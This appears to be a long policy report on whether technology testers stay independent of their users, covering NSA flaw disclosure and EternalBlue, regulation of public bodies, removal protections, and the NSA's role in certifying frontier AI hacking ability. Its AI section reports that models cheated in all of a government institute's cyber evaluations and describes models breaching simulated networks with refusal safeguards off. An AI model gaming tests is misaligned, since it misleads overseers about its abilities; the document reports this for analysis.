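The NSA has sometimes helped make public technology more secure. In the 1990s, its advice strengthened a hash function it had given NIST. In January 2020, it announced that it had found a serious flaw in Windows 10 and reported it to Microsoft. The flaw let attackers make malicious software appear to come from a trusted company. The NSA had reported flaws before, but this was the first time Microsoft had publicly credited it for one.

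These examples show that spies can help defenders, but they don't show that the two must share a director. The panel expected separate agencies to keep exchanging information. France and Germany have civilian cybersecurity agencies outside their foreign intelligence services, though Germany's grew out of part of its service in 1991. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its Canadian counterpart are each part of their country's signals intelligence agency. Outsiders can't easily tell which design works better, because the most useful evidence, the attacks these governments prevented and the flaws they kept secret, is classified.

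### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

When a US agency discovers a previously unknown software flaw, it can tell the manufacturer, which will normally fix the flaw for everyone, or keep it secret and use it for hacking. The government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It wrote the first version of the process in 2010, used it little until 2014, and published a revised charter in November 2017.

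Under the charter, the agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. A secretariat alerts the other agencies, which have five business days to say whether the flaw affects them and whether they agree with the recommendation. If they disagree, their experts try to settle the disagreement. If they can't, it goes to a review board representing ten departments and agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury and the CIA. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses the vote can appeal to the White House.

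The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, as well as the effects on American companies and allies. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the manufacturer within seven business days. Otherwise, the board reconsiders its decision every year.

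This gives a vote to agencies with no stake in spying, which they would not have if the NSA decided alone. But the NSA runs the secretariat. In 2016 Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House officials, proposed that Homeland Security run it instead. A 2017 Senate bill would have made that department chair of the board, but it did not pass. Some flaws also escape review. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

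The published figures are hard to interpret. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. In the first official count under the newer process, the government reported 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023, including ten flaws it had kept after an earlier review. The count omitted the number of flaws the government was still keeping, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it discloses.

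### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker take control of a machine over a network without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years to gather a great deal of valuable intelligence. They said officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft. It is not publicly known whether the interagency board ever considered the flaw.

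In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. A month later, the group published one of the tools, EternalBlue. On May 12, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread from computer to computer, locked users' files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The US government later blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue, along with stolen passwords, to spread NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

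The NSA's defenders point out that the victims of both attacks could have protected themselves by installing the patch, and argue that the agency's mistake was losing the tool, not keeping the flaw secret. Both points have some merit, but many organizations take months or years to install updates. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, far fewer computers would still have been vulnerable in 2017. The agency would also have given up five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders can't judge.

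The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends partly on how often someone else finds it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.7 percent of them within a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records of flaws in browsers and phones and put yearly rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent. If the rate stayed constant, the chance that someone else would find a flaw within five years would be about 25 percent on RAND's figure and at least 56 percent on that of *Taking Stock*. The samples were quite different, and neither estimate includes theft, which is how EternalBlue got out. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese group was using versions of other NSA tools in March 2016, five months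 before the Shadow Brokers appeared.

The people who decide whether to keep a flaw secret resemble the user in the earlier arithmetic who bears only a quarter of the loss. The NSA got intelligence from EternalBlue, while shipping companies and British hospitals suffered much of the damage. The NSA is in a similar position now that it has to judge how dangerous AI models are at hacking, since a model that can find new flaws is also useful for spying.

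### Can one part of government regulate another?

Moving a decision to an outside regulator helps only if the regulator can make a government agency obey. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested this with environmental law, which applies to many public and private facilities that do the same work. They expected public facilities to break the rules more often. A private utility can usually pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public one may have to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. Regulators also have less power over public facilities, because a fine takes money from the public they are trying to protect, and they can hardly shut down a city's water supply. A government body may also get the rules changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish,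 then won an exemption from Congress.

Konisky and Teodoro studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. The study also covered 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013, 89 percent of them public. Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities after adjusting for state, year, past violations, local conditions such as poverty, and facility features such as the source of a utility's water.

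| Outcome in a given year | Public compared with private | Size relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking any clean air rule | 1 percentage point higher | 9% |
| Chance of a high-priority clean air violation | 1 percentage point higher | 20% |
| Drinking water health violations | 0.02 more per utility | 14% |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 0.18 more per utility | 29% |

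All four differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. The evidence on punishment was weaker. Public power plants and hospitals that broke clean air rules were about 20 percent less likely to be fined. They were also slightly less likely to face any penalty, and public water utilities were slightly less likely to face formal action, but chance could explain both of those differences. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large facility under the Clean Air Act, public ones still had more violations, but that difference was no longer statistically significant.

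The results suggest that a separate regulator has a harder time regulating government bodies than companies, though the effects are modest. The results may not apply to a federal agency such as the NSA or the Pentagon, because most of the public facilities studied belonged to local governments. Only 15 of the power plants and 73 of the water utilities were federal.

The study also can't show whether an agency tests its own technology less honestly than an outsider would. The Environmental Protection Agency and the states were the outside regulators for both the public and private facilities, so the study did not compare combined roles with separate ones. Both public and private water utilities collect their own samples. The larger number of testing failures at public utilities could reflect tight budgets or poor management as easily as a wish to hide bad water.

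## Which protections of independence held under pressure?

Konisky and Teodoro's figures compare public facilities with private ones, so they can't show which features of a tester's independence survive pressure from its superiors. The earlier cases give a rough answer. In the table, "held" means a protection still worked after the pressure, "weakened" means it worked less well, and "lost" means it failed on the point in dispute. "None" means the body never had the protection. A dash means there was no known pressure on the protection, or too little public evidence to judge.

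| Body and period | Line of command | Appointment and removal | Budget and staff | Access to data | Right to publish | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons test office, 2025–26 | Held | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Held |
| FDA, Gulf War waiver, 1990–91 | Held | None | — | Weakened | — | Weakened |
| FDA, defense bill, 2017 | Held | None | — | — | — | Held |
| Module validation program, 2024–26 | — | None | Weakened | — | — | Held |
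| NIST as standard-setter, 1989–2013 | Weakened | None | — | Lost | Weakened | Lost |
| Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff, 1956–74 | None | None | Weakened | — | Weakened | Weakened |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025–26 | Weakened | Lost | — | — | — | Weakened |
| NSA's defensive side, 2013–19 | Weakened | None | — | — | — | — |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. NIST always had the legal right to refuse a standard, but it approved Dual_EC without learning where the NSA's numbers came from, so the table lists its power to block as lost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) row reflects two events in 2025. In February, President Trump ordered independent commissions to send their major rules to the White House for review, and in June he fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. Britain's Military Aviation Authority has no row because there is no public record of a minister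 trying to weaken it.

The power to block held in three of the seven cases where it came under pressure. Budgets, access to data and the right to publish were reduced or lost every time they came under pressure.

The likely reason is that a power to block stays in effect unless someone acts to remove it. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and the Pentagon can't start full-rate production until the Director of the weapons test office has reported. An official who wants to go ahead anyway has to change the law or openly break it. A budget, by contrast, needs a new request and approval every year, and a hostile superior can request less. Data and publication also depend on other people's continued cooperation. The weapons testers lost their data when a contractor's work stopped, and CAISI reportedly stopped publishing because of an order.

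But a tester with the power to block also needs the other protections to use it well. NIST had too little expertise and information to challenge the NSA. The FDA could set conditions for giving troops experimental drugs but couldn't watch what happened in a war zone. At the Atomic Energy Commission, the people with the final say on safety also wanted the reactors built. A direct reporting line is not enough either. In 2025, the weapons test Director could still go straight to the Secretary of Defense, but the Secretary was making the cuts.

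### Protection against removal

American lawyers have traditionally treated protection against removal as the defining feature of an independent agency. Under this protection, the president may fire an official only for a reason such as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld it for the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

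In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal listed in the FTC Act. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 case. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to fire anyone who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies, all of which the Court considered executive. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the history was much less clear and that the ruling left lower courts to guess how far it reached.

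The decision formally covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar protections at dozens of other commissions as being on "precarious legal footing". The NRC is likely one of them, since it writes binding rules and licenses private companies. Congress separated it from the promoters of nuclear power in 1974, but a president who wants reactors approved faster can now probably replace its members at will.

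The Federal Reserve is an exception, at least for now. On the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had not let a Fed governor argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Bomboy calls the ruling narrow, while the Congressional Research Service reads it as upholding the Fed's protections because of the bank's unusual history.

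*Slaughter* changes little for a test office with a single head. The president could always fire the weapons test Director, as long as he told Congress why. The duty to give Congress a reason doesn't limit whom he can fire, so it probably survives. The heads of the FDA and NIST never had protection against removal either.

After the ruling, Congress can no longer count on protecting a certifier by giving its head a fixed term and allowing removal only for cause. It may have more freedom with a body that only tests and reports. The Supreme Court noted that an earlier case had distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress do its own work. It also said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it.

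Congress may therefore have to choose between a tester whose head the president can't fire and a certifier that can block a product. Judging by the table, the power to block matters more. But the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, so the president might be able to fire even the head of a body that only tests.

The Congressional Research Service lists other tools that Congress still has. Congress can require a quorum before a commission acts, or require more than a simple majority, which on a commission balanced between the parties would mean getting a vote from the minority. Neither rule works for an office with one head. The Senate can also refuse to confirm a nominee, but the office may then be run by a temporary head the Senate never approved, as the weapons test office was for at least nine months.

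The Court did not settle whether the president may directly fire lower-ranking officials. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling could also affect job protections for career civil servants. At a testing office, those protections may matter more than the director's, because career staff find most of the faults. But even strong protection against being fired for an unwelcome finding wouldn't have saved many of the weapons testers' jobs, because Hegseth abolished the posts.

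### Statutes, orders and memos

A tester's authority may come from a statute, an executive order or a department's memo. These sources differ mainly in who can undo them. Repealing a statute takes both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. A president can revoke an executive order alone, and a cabinet secretary can usually withdraw a department's memo within hours.

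The weapons test office has kept its main powers under section 139, even though more than 20 laws have amended the section since 1983, according to CounselStack's amendment notes. Its duty to publish an annual report was less secure. In 2016 Congress gave the report an end date of January 2021. It later moved the date to 2025 and then to 2026, before removing it in December 2021. If Congress had kept the first date, the Pentagon could have stopped issuing the report without breaking that law.

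A memo can also undermine a statute, as the 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA did without a vote in Congress. No statute protects Britain's Military Aviation Authority or the NSA's new role in judging AI models, and a president could move that role to another agency by signing a new order.

An executive order can start a testing program in weeks and correct a bad design just as quickly, while a statute can lock in a bad design for decades. But an executive order suits a temporary program better than one that has to survive a president who dislikes its findings.

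### Keeping a duty but losing the staff

Laws usually specify what a tester must do but not how thoroughly. For example, the weapons test Director must approve each major test plan in writing and report on the results, but can meet both requirements even if a single analyst spent only an afternoon on the details. A department can therefore obey the law while giving the office too few people to find many problems.

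Work that the law doesn't explicitly require is the easiest to drop, so GAO asked Congress to consider requiring oversight of fast-track and classified programs. Congress had already given the oversight office extra money for fast-track programs, but most of them were still not on the list of programs it oversaw.

A funding floor, a legal minimum for an agency's money or staff, is the most direct remedy. The budget rule in section 904, which Congress passed after the cuts, is a weak floor because it sets no figure. The same section more strongly protects seven named programs, including the red teams that attack military networks and groups that study how aircraft survive enemy fire. Until September 30, 2027, the Secretary may not close, merge, transfer or shrink these programs, and must give the Director enough money and people to run them. The Secretary can make an exception only by acting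 through the Director, sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days.

This provision should be harder to evade, because it is easier to tell whether the Pentagon has closed a program than whether a budget was sufficient. But it can't have directly caused the recovery of the red teams' posts, since Military Times dates the office's partial recovery to September 2025 and the law took effect that December. The Pentagon may have been responding to the bill while it was still in Congress, or may have decided that it had cut too much.

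A minimum number of staff would be even clearer, but it would have to count people rather than authorized posts, since some of the office's posts were vacant even before the cuts. The law would also need to protect senior positions, or a department could meet the minimum by replacing experienced engineers with new graduates. The drawback is that the minimum may stay in law after the office no longer needs that many staff.

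Audits and reporting duties help Congress notice the damage but don't reverse it. GAO published its audit 13 months after Hegseth's memo, when many of the people who lost their jobs had presumably found others, and GAO could only recommend changes, not order them. In the spotted owl case, the law let private citizens sue when an agency ignored its duties, but Section 139 gives soldiers and taxpayers no similar right to sue over a shortage of weapons testers.

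The damage may also last longer than the cuts. *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021* argues that autonomy attracts people who care about policy and encourages them to build expertise. If that is right, an office that has just lost most of its staff through a two-page memo will find it hard to recruit good replacements, even if its budget is restored.

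### Measuring independence

Political scientists have tried to measure independence across far more agencies. Selin (2013), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, recorded 50 features of the laws governing 321 federal agencies and bureaus. These included whether the head has a fixed term, whether the White House reviews the agency's rules, and whether the agency has its own source of money.

Selin could not observe independence directly, so she used a statistical model that treats the legal features as imperfect signs of it. In simplified form, the model assumes that

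feature = baseline + weight × independence + random error.

A feature's weight shows how closely it is associated with independence. The computer estimates the weights and the agencies' scores together, from how the features cluster. Selin used 27 of the 50 features and gave each agency two scores. One measures limits on who can run the agency, including rules on appointment and removal, and the other measures limits on political review of its decisions. Both scales have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

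| Agency | Limits on who runs it | Limits on political review |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.87 | 3.82 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| FDA | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| NIST | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| Veterans Health Administration | −0.62 | −0.28 |
| NSA | −0.74 | −0.27 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | −0.79 | 2.08 |

The margins of error are wide, about 0.6 in the first column and 0.9 in the second, so the scores don't really distinguish NIST from the NSA on political review, for example. Selin did not score the weapons test office. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies civilian aircraft, shows why two scores are better than one. The president can fire its head at will, but the law shields many of its decisions from White House review.

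Selin then compared the scores with a survey from 2007 and 2008, in which about 2,400 federal executives rated the White House's influence over their agencies from 0 to 4. Across the 86 agencies with enough data, each extra point on the political review scale was associated with a 0.26-point lower influence rating, after adjusting for agency size, ideology and congressional oversight. Limits on who runs the agency made almost no difference to the ratings.

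This fits the cases, in which protection against removal seldom decided the outcome. But Selin points out that a president who has already put loyal people in charge doesn't need to interfere, so the staff may not notice any influence. The survey also measured executives' opinions in ordinary times, not whether an agency survived an attack. The scores are based on the statutes as of 2013 and omit side agreements like the one between NIST and the NSA. *Slaughter* and the 2025 order on White House review have since weakened some of the protections the scores count.

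### Why did some testers do better than others?

Good legal design is the obvious explanation, and the best evidence for it is the weapons test office, which faced two attacks. In 1994 and 1995, critics asked Congress to reduce the office's powers or repeal its law, and failed. In 2025 Hegseth left the law alone and cut the staff, which the law didn't stop him from doing on his own. The comparison is imperfect because the president, Congress and the Pentagon's priorities had all changed in those 30 years.

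In other cases, the law explains less. NIST had a clear statute in 1987 and still gave in to the NSA, while the Military Aviation Authority has lasted since 2010 without one. Legal scholars commonly believe that Congress protects agency heads from removal more often when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber, although Corrigan and Revesz (2017), in *The Genesis of Independent Agencies*, note that the evidence comes from a single study. A protected agency may therefore survive because of the politicians who chose to protect it, rather than because of the legal protection itself.

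A second explanation is that powerful outsiders defend some testers. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon describe research that attributes an agency's autonomy to its reputation and networks of allies as well as its legal structure. Drug companies complain about the FDA, but its approval persuades doctors and insurers to trust their drugs, and patients want those drugs checked. Encryption vendors need NIST's certificates to sell to the government. By contrast, few companies would lose money if the Pentagon tested its weapons less.

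This explanation fits the overall pattern, but it fits the details less well. In the 2017 dispute, the FDA's most visible defenders were the members of Congress who oversaw it. The weapons test office won the Senate's unanimous support in 1995 without an industry behind it. Support from vendors may also make a certifier more lenient even as it helps the certifier survive, because vendors want certificates quickly. When the encryption program's queue grew too long, the program issued temporary certificates after less rigorous reviews.

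Disasters explain why governments create independent testers better than they explain why those testers last. The loss of the Nimrod led to Britain's new regulator, and the Sergeant York and the Bradley gave the Pentagon's test office early chances to prove its worth. The office survived in 1995, when those failures were already about a decade old, though memories of them had surely faded further by 2025. Disasters don't always explain the creation of testers either, since Congress created the NRC without a deadly reactor accident to prompt it. Nor does a scandal always lead to more separation. After Snowden, the NSA merged its two sides more closely.

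Some testers may have stayed independent because nobody tried hard to weaken them. The encryption program lost staff in cuts that affected much of NIST, but there is no sign that anyone was targeting its certificates. Users may also leave a certifier alone when they have another way to get what they need. The VA has little reason to attack the FDA over a drug like Aduhelm because it can decline to buy it. The Pentagon had more reason in 2017, since it couldn't freely use the plasma it wanted, but Congress gave it a faster route through the FDA before the dispute went further.

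These cases can't show which explanation matters most. Two of the table's eight rows concern the FDA and two concern NIST, and the explanations overlap. The FDA has a strong legal veto, influential allies and a long history of drug scandals, so nobody can tell which of these protected it in 2017. The NRC is the only body in the table whose leaders had legal protection against removal, and it lost that protection through a court case about a different agency. Separating the effect of the law from the effect of allies would take a case in which a tester with a strong veto and no outside allies faced a determined attack.

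## Who tests frontier AI for cyber capability, and who uses it?

The NSA both judges frontier AI models and uses them, which makes frontier AI a new example of combined roles. It can't supply the missing case, though, because no US agency has a formal veto over AI models. CAISI, the US government's civilian tester, has almost stopped publishing. The most detailed public results come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), so its work is the best guide to what these tests measure.

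### What a cyber test measures

The simplest tests are short, self-contained tasks, such as finding a weakness in one program and exploiting it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* summarizes the results as a single number, the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. A task's length is the estimated time a human expert would need, based on timed attempts for more than a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, the figure was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

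By May this method was reaching its limit. The institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos, completed all six every time, even though the institute capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Without the cap, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a time.

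Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A newer version of the model then completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. A model's test results can therefore go out of date without a new release, much as an encryption certificate covers only one exact version of a module.

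On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results from the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the range as a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The two OpenAI models started on a machine connected to the network but had no account there. They had to take control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled form of the main administrator's password. The testers planted no way in and told the models only the goal.

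GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Most took longer than the five hours in the headline. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would still get a perfect score in 12 runs about once in 20 tries, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails. The median run used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the cap on the short tasks, so a tester with a small budget could easily have missed this ability.

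The result has several other limits. The institute had turned off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated protection, but nobody monitored it or responded to the attack. One of Windows' defenses for stored passwords was off because it did not work well on simulated machines, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network. On the other hand, a larger budget or a skilled human partner might have made the models more dangerous. The test showed what the models could do to a small, well-secured network that nobody was guarding, but it did not measure the chance that a criminal with the public version could rob a bank.

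Testers also have to check how a model got its answer, because a model that cheats gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Another test can give a quite different picture of the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, covers attacks on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
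|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor and beat Zero Energy every time, but it solved none of the Elite challenges. It also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as dangerously capable depends on the certifier's choice of test and threshold, both of which are classified in the United States.

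### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, set up the American system. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to design a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

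The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, makes that determination. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. They can object, but the order does not give them a vote, so in Biber's terms they are lobbyists rather than regulators. NIST, which houses CAISI, is consulted on the process as a whole, but the director does not have to consult it on the determination itself.

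The order's wording does not make entirely clear whether the director determines only the threshold or also which models are covered. Read literally, it may mean only the threshold, but Defense One and Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* both take it to include deciding which models are covered, and the order names nobody else to do that.

The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The company can also help choose these partners, who may get the model well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not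 want to endanger America's lead over China.

Developers can't refuse the label, even though they can refuse to give access. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer can't rely on it to challenge an NSA decision it thinks is mistaken.

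Under the section's final clause, nothing in the section authorizes the government to require a license or advance approval for a new model. This is narrower than a ban on such requirements, because it leaves in place any power the government has under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

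The same analysis identifies several gaps. The order provides no new money. Important developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. If the government collects sensitive details about many models, its files also become a target for spies.

Another gap appeared later that summer, when the White House told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found in 2026 that the best of these, including China's DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag continues, untested open models will have the ability that makes a closed model "covered" within months of its release.

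### Who fills the five roles?

| Role | Who fills it | Is the NSA one of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies | No |
| Tester | The NSA, with the Treasury and CISA, under the order; CAISI also evaluates models | Yes |
| Standard-setter | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Yes |
| Certifier | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Yes |
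| User | Intelligence and defense agencies, civilian agencies, companies and the public | Yes |

The NSA also combines most of these roles for Type 1 encryption, but its incentives are harder to predict for AI. A model labeled "covered" has not failed the test, and the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals and community banks get covered models where appropriate, so that they can defend themselves. The label also brings a model into the early-access program, so a low threshold would let the NSA see more models before anyone else.

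The NSA may also have reasons to keep its findings quiet. If it announced that a model could break into a widely used product, the product's maker would look for the flaw and fix it, and the NSA might lose a flaw it wanted to use. A conflict of interest could therefore lead the NSA to label too many models, or to tell developers and the public too little about them, rather than to be too lenient. Outsiders are unlikely to notice either problem while the benchmark is secret.

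The case for giving the NSA these roles is its expertise. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models. That may be true of US agencies, but Britain's AISI, a civilian body, built Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. A civilian tester may therefore need advice from an intelligence agency, as NIST did with encryption, without having to let that agency decide.

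### The NSA as a user

After the order came out, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and planned to make full use of it, Defense One reported. He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. "Access" could range from using a company's ordinary service to running a model on the agency's own classified machines. Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law.

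The president has told the agency to adopt advanced AI models quickly. National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump signed three days after the executive order, directs defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Defense One reports that it calls for them to do so without delay and to buy from several companies to avoid depending on one. The memorandum also requires the systems to be reliable and controllable. But an agency can show that it has adopted a model more easily than it can show that it tested the model thoroughly, and Biber expects this kind of imbalance to lead to neglect.

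The details of what the NSA does with the models come from unnamed sources. According to Defense One, current and former officials told The New York Times that the agency was experimenting with Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If the officials are right, the NSA values the same ability in Mythos that it has to measure as a danger.

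The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA nevertheless got exceptions that let it keep working with the company. Parts of the agency also lost access to Mythos 5 during a separate dispute over export controls, until the administration lifted the restrictions. The certifier thus depends on a developer that its department is fighting in court. This could bias its judgment in either direction, though there is no public evidence that it has.

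### The encryption warnings

In December 2026, one case affected the NSA's interests both as a codebreaker and as a protector of American networks. On December 2, the agency and several technology companies announced that at least one important encryption method was weaker than experts had thought. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their moves to newer encryption.

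Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies did not consider the threat immediate, and the weaknesses did not affect the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Both were restricting customers' ability to look for such weaknesses. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential". On a podcast on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies conduct this research and "who sees what when".

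Anonymous sources describe much heavier government involvement. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three paused.

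*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters article reprinted by Geo News, is more definite. Its two unnamed sources said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google had practically stopped in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry, limit what customers could do, and let the agency see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions. Altman's remarks make the reported request more believable, since he spoke of the government's control over the research as settled.

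The proposed first look resembles the 1989 agreement that let the NSA review new civilian security techniques before they became public. That agreement covered NIST, a government agency, while the new rules would reach private researchers. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thought the rules would fail because foreign AI companies could do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The other said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

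Some evidence so far suggests that the NSA put defense first. VandeHei reports that it warned the public sooner than even the companies expected and gave advice on what to do. Keeping a flaw quiet while people prepare a fix is also normal. But the private talks had gone on since the summer, and outsiders can't know whether the agency used the weaknesses in the meantime or what else the companies showed it. A first-look rule would make this problem permanent, because the country's main codebreaking agency would learn of each new weakness before the people who rely on the encryption.

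VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he mostly approves of it. These claims are harder to assess because he does not name the models, the companies, his sources or the legal power officials used, and no official has confirmed them.

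If it is true, the voluntary framework has given the government an informal veto. A company that sells to the government, or worries about export controls, may treat a request as an order. By contrast, the law defines the FDA's veto, and a company can appeal it. When a developer gives in to a private request, there is no public decision to examine, so outsiders can't tell whether the government stopped a model because it was dangerous or because an agency wanted more time with exclusive access to it.

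### How CAISI lost ground

CAISI was the obvious candidate for a civilian check on the NSA's judgments. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST could get major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and did not include every leading developer. The center often published results anyway. In late 2024 it and AISI released joint evaluations of models from both companies, and in May 2026 it reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

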